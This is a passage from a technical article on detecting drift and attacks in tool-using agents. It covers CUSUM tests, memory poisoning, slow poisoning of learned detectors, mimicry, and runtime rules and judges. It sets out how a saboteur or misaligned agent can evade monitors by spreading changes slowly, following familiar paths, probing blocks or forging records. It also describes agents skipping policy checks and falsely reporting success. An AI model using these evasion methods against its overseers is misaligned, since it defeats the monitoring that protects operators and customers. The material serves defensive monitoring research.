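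A proof explains this result. If behavior changes suddenly and then stays the same, a reference made up of the last *w* steps can expose the change only during the next *w* steps, because after that it contains only the new behavior. A saboteur can therefore spread the same number of bad answers over more and more windows, until the change within each is too small to detect. The proof assumes that bad answers move the chart by a roughly predictable amount, and it covers changes only up to a certain total size. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all honest learning and catch every saboteur.

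The refund agent's operator faces the same choice. A fixed map will flag more and more harmless runs as customers and products change. A map that relearns from last month's runs will stop flagging a skipped policy check if the agent's skips become more frequent slowly enough.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a large shop's refund agent emails the customer right after 5% of its look-ups, mostly to ask for a correct order number. After a model update, the share rises to 10%. A threshold for single runs can't detect this change, because the fixed map still gives the transition a surprise of 4.3 bits. Each of these runs gets the same score as before, so the monitor flags either all of them or none, however frequent they become.

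The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), adds up weak evidence over many observations. After every look-up, it updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agent's latest step if the share is 10% divided by its probability if the share is 5%. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*.

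- If the agent emails the customer, ℓ = ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
- If it does anything else, ℓ = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

About 13 other steps cancel out what one email adds to the total. When emails make up 5% of steps, there are 19 other steps for every email, so the total keeps falling back to zero, the lowest value the formula allows. At 10%, there are only 9 other steps per email, so the total climbs.

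It climbs by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per look-up. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behavior and the old, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives the expected delay for a large threshold *h* as *h* divided by this divergence. With *h* = 8, that is about 390 look-ups, in which the agent sends about 39 of these emails instead of the usual 19 or 20. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would get the alarm within an hour, but a shop with 20 a day would wait almost three weeks.

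Raising the threshold *h* lengthens the delay in proportion but makes false alarms exponentially rarer. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*^*h* observations.

| Threshold *h* | Expected delay, in look-ups | Average look-ups before a false alarm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 190 | 55 |
| 8 | 390 | 2,980 |
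| 12 | 580 | 163,000 |

The bound is very cautious in this example, where the actual average with *h* = 8 is more than 200,000 look-ups. But an operator will probably want a separate test for each transition. With 51 transitions, as in the SWE-agent map, those tests would raise roughly 51 times as many false alarms. Raising *h* by ln 51 ≈ 3.9 compensates for this but adds about 190 look-ups to the delay.

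This test has the shortest worst-case delay of any test with the same average time to a false alarm, if the shares before and after the change are known. In practice, the operator has to guess the share after the change. A test designed for a rise to 10% will hardly ever react to a rise to 7%, because the total climbs on average only if the share exceeds about 7.2%. The operator could design the test for a rise to 6% instead, but detecting such a small change takes about 8,100 look-ups.

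The original 5% share is also uncertain. If the shop estimated it from only 100 look-ups, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The true share could easily have been 8% all along, in which case the total would tend to climb from the first day.

The original share also has to stay fixed during the test. If the shop keeps re-estimating it from recent look-ups, the estimate rises to 10% as well and the total stops climbing. Helm and colleagues point out that CUSUM therefore doesn't resolve their dilemma. It can miss a slow saboteur if the reference moves, but if the reference stays fixed, legitimate drift adds up until it triggers an alarm.

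Even a correct alarm means only that the agent's behavior has changed. The refund agent may be turning customers away without checking the policy, or more customers may be mistyping their order numbers. Somebody has to read a sample of the runs to find out which. Xie's paper, a discussion piece without experiments, suggests running change detectors on scores linked to results, such as how often people correct the agent. A rise in refusals that the shop later reverses would be better evidence of harm than a rise in emails.

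### How much do agents drift?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, but they are all simulated. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, including how often agents use each tool and in what order, into a score where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline. Across 847 workflows, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted badly.

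Rath simulated these systems instead of running them, so the numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, and an operator can't use them to predict how fast a real agent will drift. The index is more useful as a checklist of things to measure. Even then, 20 interactions make a poor baseline, since a step that occurs in 5% of interactions has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of them.

Kaplan's experiments used real language models, but measured their answers to questions rather than the steps of agents. The questions tested, for example, whether a model would pass up extra resources or accept being shut down. Another language model classified the answers as aligned or not. Kaplan first ran a null test, comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions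 about self-interest. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

An operator can run a null test on a behavior map by comparing two sets of runs from a period when nothing changed. If each set contains 200 look-ups and the true share of direct emails is 5%, the difference in that share between the sets has a standard error of about 2.2 points. By Kaplan's rule, the smallest difference this comparison detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 points. If the shop compared only two weeks of 200 look-ups each, it would often miss a rise from 5% to 10%. CUSUM would keep accumulating evidence of the rise over later weeks.

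Kaplan then caused drift deliberately by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice. In some versions, part or all of the advice was subtly harmful. Qwen's rate of aligned answers about self-interest was 12 points lower when all of the advice was harmful than when all of it was correct. In an earlier trial with seven kinds of questions, the overall score had not changed because the shift was concentrated in a few kinds. Averaging surprise across all runs could similarly hide a change in one transition, which is a good reason to test transitions separately.

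Reasoning before answering hid much of Qwen's drift. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model's share of aligned answers was 30 points lower. An operator who switches off reasoning to save money may therefore expose a change that was already in the model, and a map learned with reasoning on could give no warning of it. The record of how a map was learned should include the reasoning setting.

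### Drift through memory

An agent with persistent memory can change its behavior even if its model, tools and users stay the same. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory drift" for cases where a misleading or malicious record changes what an agent does. The effect can be sudden, and it can recur for as long as the agent keeps retrieving the record.

In one example, an agent retrieves five records before it searches for a flight and pays. A suspicious-looking record has no effect, but a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address, which leads the agent to leak the customer's credentials and report a successful booking. If the agent calls its usual tools in the usual order, neither a map of tool names nor CUSUM run on the map's transitions will detect the attack.

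DriftGuard looks for the record that caused the change. It runs the agent twice from just before an action, once with all the records intact and once with one record neutralized. A language model neutralizes the record by removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts. DriftGuard then checks whether the agent's next action changed, the attack disappeared, a rule violation disappeared, and the agent now completed its task. It repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote, because an agent may act differently each time.

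With five records, every action needs at least five extra continuations, which is too slow while a customer waits. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and train a smaller model on the results to estimate each record's risk before the agent acts. They report that this model identifies harmful records accurately and is fast enough for live use.

Replays could also help explain an alarm from a behavior map. If the refund agent has started emailing more customers directly, the shop can replay some of those runs in a test environment without the agent's most recent memories. If the agent goes back to its old behavior, the memories are the likely cause.

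### Slow poisoning

An attacker can also cause drift on purpose, by feeding a learning detector data that makes a later attack look normal. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this on a detector of unusual traffic in a research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the normal variation, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The simulated attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned attack, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

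Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks that flooded the network with traffic. Adding an average of 10% more traffic to the affected links for a week raised the miss rate to 24%. In a slower version called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by only 5% each week, and after three weeks the attack had a 50% chance of evading detection. As a defense, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme data. The new detector resisted the poisoning and, when poisoned, raised fewer false alarms than the original.

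Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much poisoning an attack needs. Their detector represents each request as a point and flags any point farther than a fixed radius from the center, which is the average of past points. The attacker keeps sending requests that fall just inside this radius, on the side where the planned attack lies. The detector accepts and learns from each one, so the center moves toward the attack.

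How quickly this works depends on how many past points the detector keeps. Suppose it starts with 1,000 points and the attacker controls all new data. To move the center by three radii, the attacker needs 3,000 points if the detector always keeps 1,000, but at least 19,000 if it keeps every point. Keeping every point is much safer in theory, but it makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate change. It also offered little extra protection against the 20 kinds of real web attack that Kloft and Laskov examined, because these required moving the center by only 0.06 to 0.18 radii. To move it by 0.18 radii, the attacker needs 180 points if the detector always keeps 1,000 and about 197 if it keeps every point.

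Limiting the attacker's share of the data helps much more. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, the center's expected movement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts, because harmless points keep pulling the center back. At 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.053 radii, just short of what the easiest of the 20 attacks needed. The other attacks needed up to about 15% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated one attack that was calculated to need 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

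A 5% share takes many requests on a busy website, but only five at a shop with 100 refund requests a day. The limit also assumes that harmless traffic stays centered where it was. If customers' habits change at the same time, less of the harmless traffic pulls the center back.

Kloft and Laskov recommend holding back new data, perhaps for a day, and estimating the false positive rate before the detector learns from it. If the rate is too high, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe version. This works because moving the center far enough to admit an attack also pushes some harmless requests outside the radius. But legitimate changes in behavior also raise the false positive rate, so the safeguard can block updates when the detector is outdated.

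### Updating the map safely

A practical compromise is to keep a frozen reference map alongside an adaptive one. The adaptive map scores individual runs, so new but harmless behavior doesn't keep causing alarms. CUSUM compares the agent's overall behavior with the frozen map. Any transition that the adaptive map accepts but the frozen map would flag has become normal since the last review, and a reviewer can check these transitions one by one. The frozen map also needs careful review because, as Helm and colleagues warn, an attacker active during the reference period can influence what later counts as normal.

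The frozen map also lets the shop limit total change. Suppose 1% of refunds skip the policy check for a legitimate reason, such as a product recall, and the shop rejects any weekly update that raises this share by more than 20% of its previous value. If the share grows by 15% a week, every update passes, and after 17 weeks more than 10% of refunds skip the check. If the shop also rejects any update that puts the share more than 50% above its value in the frozen map, it will stop the growth in the third week.

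Updates are easier to check in batches than run by run. Before using a new map, the operator can test it on recent harmless runs and on stored harmful runs, to confirm that it still flags the harmful ones the old map caught. The shop can also limit how many runs from any one customer count toward the map, which makes it harder for an attacker to supply the necessary share of runs.

Flagged runs should stay out of the map until someone has reviewed them. Leaving them out permanently would protect better against poisoning, but the map would then never include legitimate new steps that had been flagged. The operator should store each version of the map with a list of the runs used to build it, so that they can undo an update if one of those runs turns out to be harmful. This matters most for methods like TraceAegis, which never removes a relation it has learned.

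After a known change of model or tools, the operator can run the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks in a test environment and review the differences before learning a new frozen map. Without this comparison, any bad behavior present in the new model from the start would count as normal. The operator shouldn't mix old and new runs, since their average may describe neither version. Until there are enough new runs to recalibrate the threshold, the shop can send every refund above a certain amount to a person.

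To catch unannounced changes, the operator can run the same test tasks every day and compare the agent's steps with those in the reference runs. A null test shows how much the steps normally vary. If the agent starts taking different steps on these tasks, its model, memory or tools have probably changed. If its steps change only in live runs, the cause is probably a change in the customers.

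## Can an attacker or the agent itself do harm while looking normal?

A map divides all possible runs into those it accepts and those it flags. If a harmful run is among the accepted ones, the monitor will miss it, however many other anomalies it catches. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, stated this in terms of two sets. *A* contains every trace that raises no alarm, and *M* contains every trace that achieves the attacker's goal. The attacker can succeed without an alarm exactly when the two sets overlap:

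*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

Mimicry is harmful behavior that someone has shaped to fall within what the map accepts as normal. A map's security depends much more on how much harm is possible within those limits than on the share of random anomalies the map catches, because attackers don't act at random.

If finite automata describe both sets, a program can compute the overlap. Wagner and Soto's program did so in under a second. An operator can use the same calculation to audit a map before relying on it. For example, the shop can test whether the original refund map accepts any run that pays a refund without an earlier policy check. It doesn't, because the only edge into the refund comes from the policy check. But the map accepts refunds above the purchase price, because it doesn't include amounts.

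Adding new normal runs to the map can make it accept a run it would have flagged before. Suppose the shop starts letting the agent email the customer a question after the policy check and pay the refund once the customer replies. These runs add an edge from email to refund. The map already had an edge from look-up to email, so it now accepts the run look-up, email, refund, email. This run skips the policy check, which came before every recorded refund. Its replay fitness is still perfect because each pair of neighboring steps is an edge in the map.

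### Mimicry against system-call monitors

Wagner and Dean sketched the idea of mimicry in 2001. Wagner and Soto tested it on pH, which descends from Forrest and colleagues' monitor. pH also slows a program down when its system calls look abnormal. They trained pH for two days on a file server handling hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server.

They then searched for a version of the attack that pH would accept. At first they found none, because the attack needed three system calls that could not be reached within the server's normal behavior, so the profile did restrict the attacker. The original attack gave the intruder an interactive session with full control of the machine, but Wagner and Soto decided that an attacker might settle for adding a privileged account to the password file. After a few hours of searching, they found a trace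 that did this with no mismatches.

The demonstration was limited. They checked the trace against the profile but didn't build a working attack from it, and they studied only one attack, one program and one monitor. They concluded that the risk exists but its size was unknown. They also assumed that the attacker knows how the monitor works and can estimate its profile. They thought this realistic because the same software behaves much the same on similar machines.

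### Short windows have blind spots

Earlier experiments with Forrest's method needed a window of at least six calls to detect every attack in the data, and nobody knew why. Tan and Maxion (2002) explained this in *Why 6?*. They defined a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in the training data although all its shorter parts do. They inserted such sequences, 2 to 9 steps long, into artificial data and varied the window from 2 to 15 steps. A monitor that stores exact sequences detected a foreign sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence.

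The number six came from a single trace of the "decode" attack on sendmail, whose shortest foreign sequence was six calls long, so a different attack could have required a longer window. *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (Tan, Killourhy and Maxion, 2002) built on this analysis to show that attackers could hide real exploits from such a monitor.

A directly-follows graph has a window of two steps, the shortest that records order. It can't detect the run that goes from look-up to email to refund, because that run contains a minimal foreign sequence of three steps, meaning that the full sequence never occurs in normal runs but each adjacent pair in it does.

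Probabilities sometimes help. Tan and Maxion also tested a detector based on a Markov model, and it found every foreign sequence at every window length. But they had built those sequences from parts that were rare in the training data. If the shop's agent seldom emails a customer right after a look-up and seldom pays right after an email, the run without the policy check will have high surprise, but if both transitions are common, its surprise will be ordinary.

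### How much room does an agent's map leave?

The maps that Cho and colleagues built rejected all random traces and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. Even a very permissive map would pass this test, so the result doesn't show that an attacker would have few ways to do harm while looking normal. Shuffling a run of 25 steps can create 24 new pairs of neighboring steps, and one unfamiliar pair is enough for rejection. If a map accepted half of all possible pairs, and the pairs were independent, it would still accept only about one shuffled run in 17 million.

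Smaller changes are more informative. The table shows the percentage of altered traces that the maps rejected because at least one step didn't fit. The collections where deleted steps were hardest to detect come first.

| Collection | Step deleted | Step replaced | Step inserted | Neighbors swapped | Last 30% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 61 | 77 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| tau2-bench airline | 77 | 78 | 90 | 93 | 97 |
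| tau2-bench retail | 80 | 79 | 92 | 95 | 100 |
| WebArena | 84 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| SWE-agent | 97 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| AgentNet | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| SWE-smith | 98 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Deleting a step from the middle of a run creates only one new pair, the steps on either side of the gap. Inserting or replacing a step usually creates two new pairs, and swapping two neighbors usually creates three. A monitor can therefore detect a missing step from only one pair, and it misses the deletion if those two steps have ever occurred next to each other for another reason.

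This matters because an agent can often skip a safety check and still complete the task. In the telecom collection, 39% of traces with a deleted step still replayed perfectly. The rate for skipped safety checks might be higher or lower, because the deleted steps were of all kinds, including final steps, whose absence a map of this type never detects. An operator can measure the rate for safety checks by deleting each required check from recorded runs and replaying the edited runs.

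The same looseness makes the map usable, because most of Cho and colleagues' new traces followed an overall order that never occurred in training. Requiring a familiar order throughout would restrict attackers more, but it would also flag most ordinary work.

### Watching more than the order

After 2002, defenders began to monitor more than the order of system calls. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) reviews the main attempts. One monitor learned which arguments were normal and detected the trace that Wagner and Soto had constructed. Others recorded the call stack, which lists the functions a program is currently executing, and accepted a call only in its usual context.

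*Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (2018) adds more detail by following the branches the processor takes while handling a call. In one example, a real request to open a file took 364 branches after a shared beginning, while a dummy request that failed took 159. A monitor that records only the name of the call can't distinguish the two. According to the paper, mimicry remains possible in theory against any model of behavior but should be much harder against a detailed one.

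A more detailed learned profile raises more false alarms because it needs more training data to cover all the normal combinations. Inoue and Somayaji found that the false positive rates of learned monitors seemed to rise roughly with the number of situations each could distinguish. They argue that the field had accepted too many false alarms in exchange for resistance to mimicry. By their count, only one of the attacks in Forrest and colleagues' original study was a realistic candidate for mimicry. They recommend combining several simple profiles, each based on a different kind of observation.

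The source of the data in a tool call is an important extra detail for agents. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses attacks that keep the intended tool but change the recipient, such as sending a refund to the wrong account. A language model turns the user's request into a set of permissions, which include the allowed sources for each argument, and an automaton checks every call against them. This could block an account number that came from a planted document even if the order of steps was normal. On the timed tasks, the overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL, an earlier defense. The permissions come from the current request, so they supplement a map of past behavior but don't make the map more precise.

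### Praetor: a map with a longer memory and limits on values

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies both older remedies, more context and more attention to arguments, to agents with structured workflows. Its system, Praetor, learns an automaton from harmless runs. Each state is a tool and up to three tools called before it. Praetor blocks any call without a recorded transition from the current state.

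With this memory, Praetor would stop the refund that follows a look-up and an email, since refunds came after an email only when a policy check had come before the email. But the memory covers only the last four steps. If the agent often exchanges several emails with a customer before paying, those steps may all be emails, and the automaton can't show whether a policy check came earlier. A predicate that records the check would work however many steps separate the check from the refund.

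Each transition also has guards on the arguments:

- A number must fall within the recorded range, widened by 5% at each end.
- A category must be one that occurred in training.
- A text must be close in meaning to the recorded texts. Praetor represents each text as an embedding and accepts a new one if it lies within a certain radius of the average.
- For arguments that the operator marks as sensitive, such as file paths, the value must match a recorded one exactly.

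Dang ran 1,000 attempts for each of five kinds of attack in each scenario. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The structured workflows are customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration. Aegis is a monitor that checks calls one at a time.

| Scenario | Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Three structured workflows | none | 79.0% |
| Three structured workflows | Aegis | 12.8% |
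| Three structured workflows | Praetor | 2.2% |
| Three structured workflows | Praetor and Aegis | 0.8% |
| Travel planner | Praetor | 8.6% |
| Research agent | Praetor | 12.6% |

Praetor averages 5.6% over all five scenarios. It did worse on the last two because those agents take more varied paths, so the automaton has to accept more.

A longer memory can make mimicry harder, but it can also cause more false alarms. Dang built a set of attacks that begin with three ordinary steps. All of them succeeded when the automaton remembered one earlier tool, 45% succeeded when it remembered two, and none succeeded when it remembered three. Remembering more than three gave no further protection against these attacks, but raised the share of harmless tasks that failed from 2.0% with three tools to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five. The 2.0% figure is rough because it comes from 2 failures in 100 tasks.

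Some of Praetor's success may come from the test data. The harmless traces came from one benchmark and the attacks from another, so some attacks used tools that no harmless trace contained. In customer service, these unfamiliar tools alone explain 42% of the blocked multi-step attempts to steal data, and a simple list of allowed tools would have stopped those too. In the operating-system scenario they explain only 15%, so most of the blocks there depended on the order of steps.

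### When the attacker adapts

Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor's includes attackers who adapt to the monitor. In one test, the attacker had seen some of the traces from which Praetor learned the customer-service map. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time when the attacker had seen 10% of the traces, 0.3% with 50% and 0.8% with 90%.

Dang attributes the low success rate to the text guards. According to the paper, the missing traces shift the attacker's estimate of the average text by more than the guard's radius for 85% of text arguments. This conflicts with the guard's definition, because every training text lies within the radius, so the average of any subset of them does too. The success rate was more likely low because the attacker's goal required values quite unlike the normal ones, such as an outside email address.

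In another test, the attacker could make 100 trial calls per target and see which ones Praetor blocked. This revealed 88% of the permitted transitions, including those to all the most valuable tools, but only 1.2% of attacks succeeded. Keeping the order of steps secret therefore gives little protection against someone who can probe the monitor, and most of the protection comes from the guards on values. Removing the check on texts raised the success rate of attacks through manipulated tools from 3.0% to 18.5%.

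The text guards let through 18% of 500 deliberately reworded values. Exact matching reduced this to 0.4%, but only if the operator had listed every sensitive argument. It also works better for a file path than for a customer's bank account, because the account will often be new.

Some detectors rely on cues that an attacker can control. Abbasi and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants text in a tool's output also controls its length, so a detector that depends on length can miss more attacks when the attacker changes it.

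### What the adversary knows and controls

An outside attacker who plants instructions in a web page or support ticket may know nothing about the map. They ask for whatever serves their goal, and the attack shows up on the map if the agent then takes an unfamiliar path. Most published tests cover this situation, where a map is most useful. Even here, an attack can look normal by luck, because the most direct way to misuse an agent may also be how people normally use it.

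A better-informed outsider can choose among goals and paths. Cho and colleagues found that agents with the same tools and tasks share most transitions even when their language models differ. Anyone who can run a similar agent can therefore learn roughly what is normal, and the operator should assume that this outsider can estimate much of the map. The shop's customer accounts, order numbers and refund limits are harder to guess. The outsider also has to act through a language model that may not follow a planted instruction exactly, and a single departure from the expected path can raise an alarm.

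The agent's own model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users don't want. Such a model can do harm without planted text, chooses every action, and sees which of its calls the monitor blocks. More importantly, the traces from which the operator learned the map may already include its harmful conduct. If the refund agent's model has always approved some refunds that the policy forbids, those runs help define normal behavior, and the monitor will accept more such refunds.

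Filtering out rare steps offers limited protection against misconduct in the training runs. Praetor removes a state if the training runs exited it fewer than three times. Misconduct that takes an unusual path in 1% of runs would appear about five times in 500 traces, which is usually enough to keep that path on the map. Cho and colleagues' filter removes only transitions that occurred once, and their training data included failed runs. Dang assumes that someone has verified every training trace as harmless and recommends recording the traces in an isolated test environment. These precautions also guard against slow poisoning by outsiders, but they are less reliable against a misaligned model that behaves well in tests or whose misconduct reviewers don't recognize.

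A map can still catch a model that starts misbehaving only after the map has been trained. Inoue and Somayaji describe a monitor that detected the use of a backdoor in ssh, a program for logging in to other computers. The backdoor's code was present throughout training, but nobody had used it, so the calls it produced weren't in the profile. Similarly, a language model's hidden tendency to do harm doesn't affect the map until the model acts on it. If the model first does so after training, the monitor can raise an alarm at unfamiliar steps but not at familiar ones.

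### Extra effort or false assurance?

A map that attackers can evade may still be worth having. Wagner and Soto couldn't get their original attack past pH and had to settle for one with a different goal. Praetor left attackers far fewer paths than they would have had with no monitor, and it logs every blocked call, so an attacker who probes it leaves a record. Inoue and Somayaji point out that people can bypass virus scanners and firewalls too, but both are widely used because they stop many real threats with acceptable drawbacks.

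Good test results can lead an operator to trust the map too much. A detection rate measured on attackers who ignore the monitor will probably fall once attackers have a reason to study it. Wagner and Soto warned that a monitor's success could cause its downfall, since people who write attack scripts would start building evasion into them. If an operator drops human approval for large refunds because the map rejects 99.9% of shuffled traces, they replace a control that worked against informed attackers with one that may not.

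The better argument depends on how much harm the accepted runs can do, which an operator can estimate. Suppose the largest refund in the shop's training data is $600. A guard like Praetor's then accepts refunds of up to $630, whatever the customer paid. On a $90 purchase, a run that looks normal can overpay by $540, and an attacker who hijacked 50 such runs a day could cost the shop $27,000 a day without an alarm. A guard that compared each refund with the purchase price would prevent the overpayment. The attacker could still redirect the legitimate $90, so the same 50 runs could cost the shop at most $4,500.

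## How does a learned map compare with written rules and language-model judges?

A guard that compares each refund with the purchase price is a written rule, because someone has to know that these two numbers should be compared. The shop could also use a judge, a second language model that reads the customer's request and checks whether the agent's steps serve it. The table compares both methods with a learned map.

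| | Learned map | Written rules | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | traces of normal runs and an abstraction | someone who knows what must not happen | a prompt that describes what to look for |
| What it can detect | unfamiliar steps, and unfamiliar values if the map includes them | the violations someone wrote down | steps that don't fit the request, including their text |
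| Time and cost per check | milliseconds, almost free | milliseconds, almost free | half a second or more, plus the price of a model call |
| Typical false alarm | a harmless new way to do the task | an exception missing from the rule | a step that the request justifies only indirectly |
| Typical miss | harm along a familiar path | a harm nobody thought of | a convincing forgery, or text written to fool the judge |
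| Reason for an alarm | a named transition and how rare it is | the rule itself | a written explanation, which may not be the real reason |

### Written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules for agents. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response if all the conditions hold. In the paper's first example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, take a fixed action such as slowing a car down, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break and let it choose another step.

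A written rule can depend on everything in the run so far, so it can require a policy check at some point before a refund, which a directly-follows graph can't do.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the kind of danger. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous tasks. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, prevented 96 of them. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a whole run took about 10 to 25 seconds.

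The results were less clear for an agent that writes and runs code. The researchers wrote 25 rules, one for each kind of risk, and gave the agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories the agent never wrote the flaw the instructions asked for, and without those categories the rules flagged 91%. The researchers read the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. Every instruction was meant to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

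Rules take work to write, and each new kind of risk may need a new one. Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from examples. Its rules for the robot had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its rules for code caught 87% of the risky programs, but some recognized only the sensitive files named in the examples. A map learned from traces can make both kinds of mistake too. Rules have the advantage that a person can read and correct them before the agent starts work.

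A monitor can also combine written rules with a learned map. ProbGuard, for example, uses a learned chain to estimate how likely the agent is to reach a harmful state that a person has defined.

### Rules depend on what the trace records

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether five general rules could work for many different agents. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The first rule is

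□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some earlier moment". The formula means that someone must approve any destructive action before the agent takes it.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks rather than running any agents. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, and its runs came from GPT-4o. STAC contains attacks made up of steps that each look harmless. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe runs of many kinds. The researchers used an existing program called MonPoly to check the rules on the STAC runs.

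| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe | 270 | 16.3% |

Kekatos and colleagues report the share of harmless runs flagged instead of precision. At a prevalence of 2%, the AgentDojo rates would give a precision of about 5%, close to that of the AlignmentCheck judge with Claude on AgentDrift. The researchers recommend these rules only for choosing runs for human review. Another limit appears in R-Judge, where most unsafe runs are harmful because of the content of their text, such as bad advice or private information.

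The false alarms occur mainly because the traces contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and can't answer questions after that, so a rule against unapproved payments becomes a rule against all payments. On the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of the ordinary runs.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask permission before changing anything. The user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of the runs. The same rules would suit τ-bench better, but it has no attacks to test them on.

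The rules got better when they could use more of the trace. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the customer's account records. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79% to 70%. This test had only 25 harmless runs, but the pattern held in 700 runs from many models, where the stricter rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it flags a subset of the same payments.

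A similar rule would help the shop catch misdirected refunds, as long as an attacker can't forge the account record. Kekatos and colleagues forged such records by adding one line to each banking run their rule had flagged, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker's account. The rule then accepted 94% of those runs. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if it came from a look-up the agent had actually made. None of the forgeries worked after that, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the look-up tool could still get past the rule.

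Without the forged lines, the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so an ordinary test would not have shown that one was unsafe.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. None of the three attack benchmarks has real timestamps, so the researchers had to create their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as one that requires consent within the past 24 hours. A learned map would benefit from the same fields, because it can't learn that approval normally comes before a payment if no trace records approvals.

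### Fast detectors and slow judges

A language-model judge can use the meaning of each step, but calling it takes time. *Trajectory Guard* replaces the judge with a small neural network trained on 5,752 ordinary traces. One part of the network turns the task into a list of 128 numbers, and another does the same for the steps. The network is trained to give a task and its own steps similar numbers, and to reconstruct the steps from their numbers. A run looks suspicious if its steps don't fit the task or the network can't reconstruct them well. Like a map, the network learns from normal runs, but it doesn't represent them as nodes and edges.

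The test used ordinary runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three unsuitable steps, such as closing the music app in the middle of a search for new songs. The detector reached an F1 of 0.92 and took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor. The most accurate of four language-model judges, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 0.95 but took 603 milliseconds. The others scored between 0.81 and 0.92 and took 557 to 892 milliseconds. All four were small or older models, so a current judge would probably be more accurate.

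The detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of the ordinary runs, which is far too many if harm is rare. It also did worse on long runs, because it has to fit every run into the same 128 numbers. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten. It scores the run as a whole, so a reviewer still has to find the step that caused the alarm.

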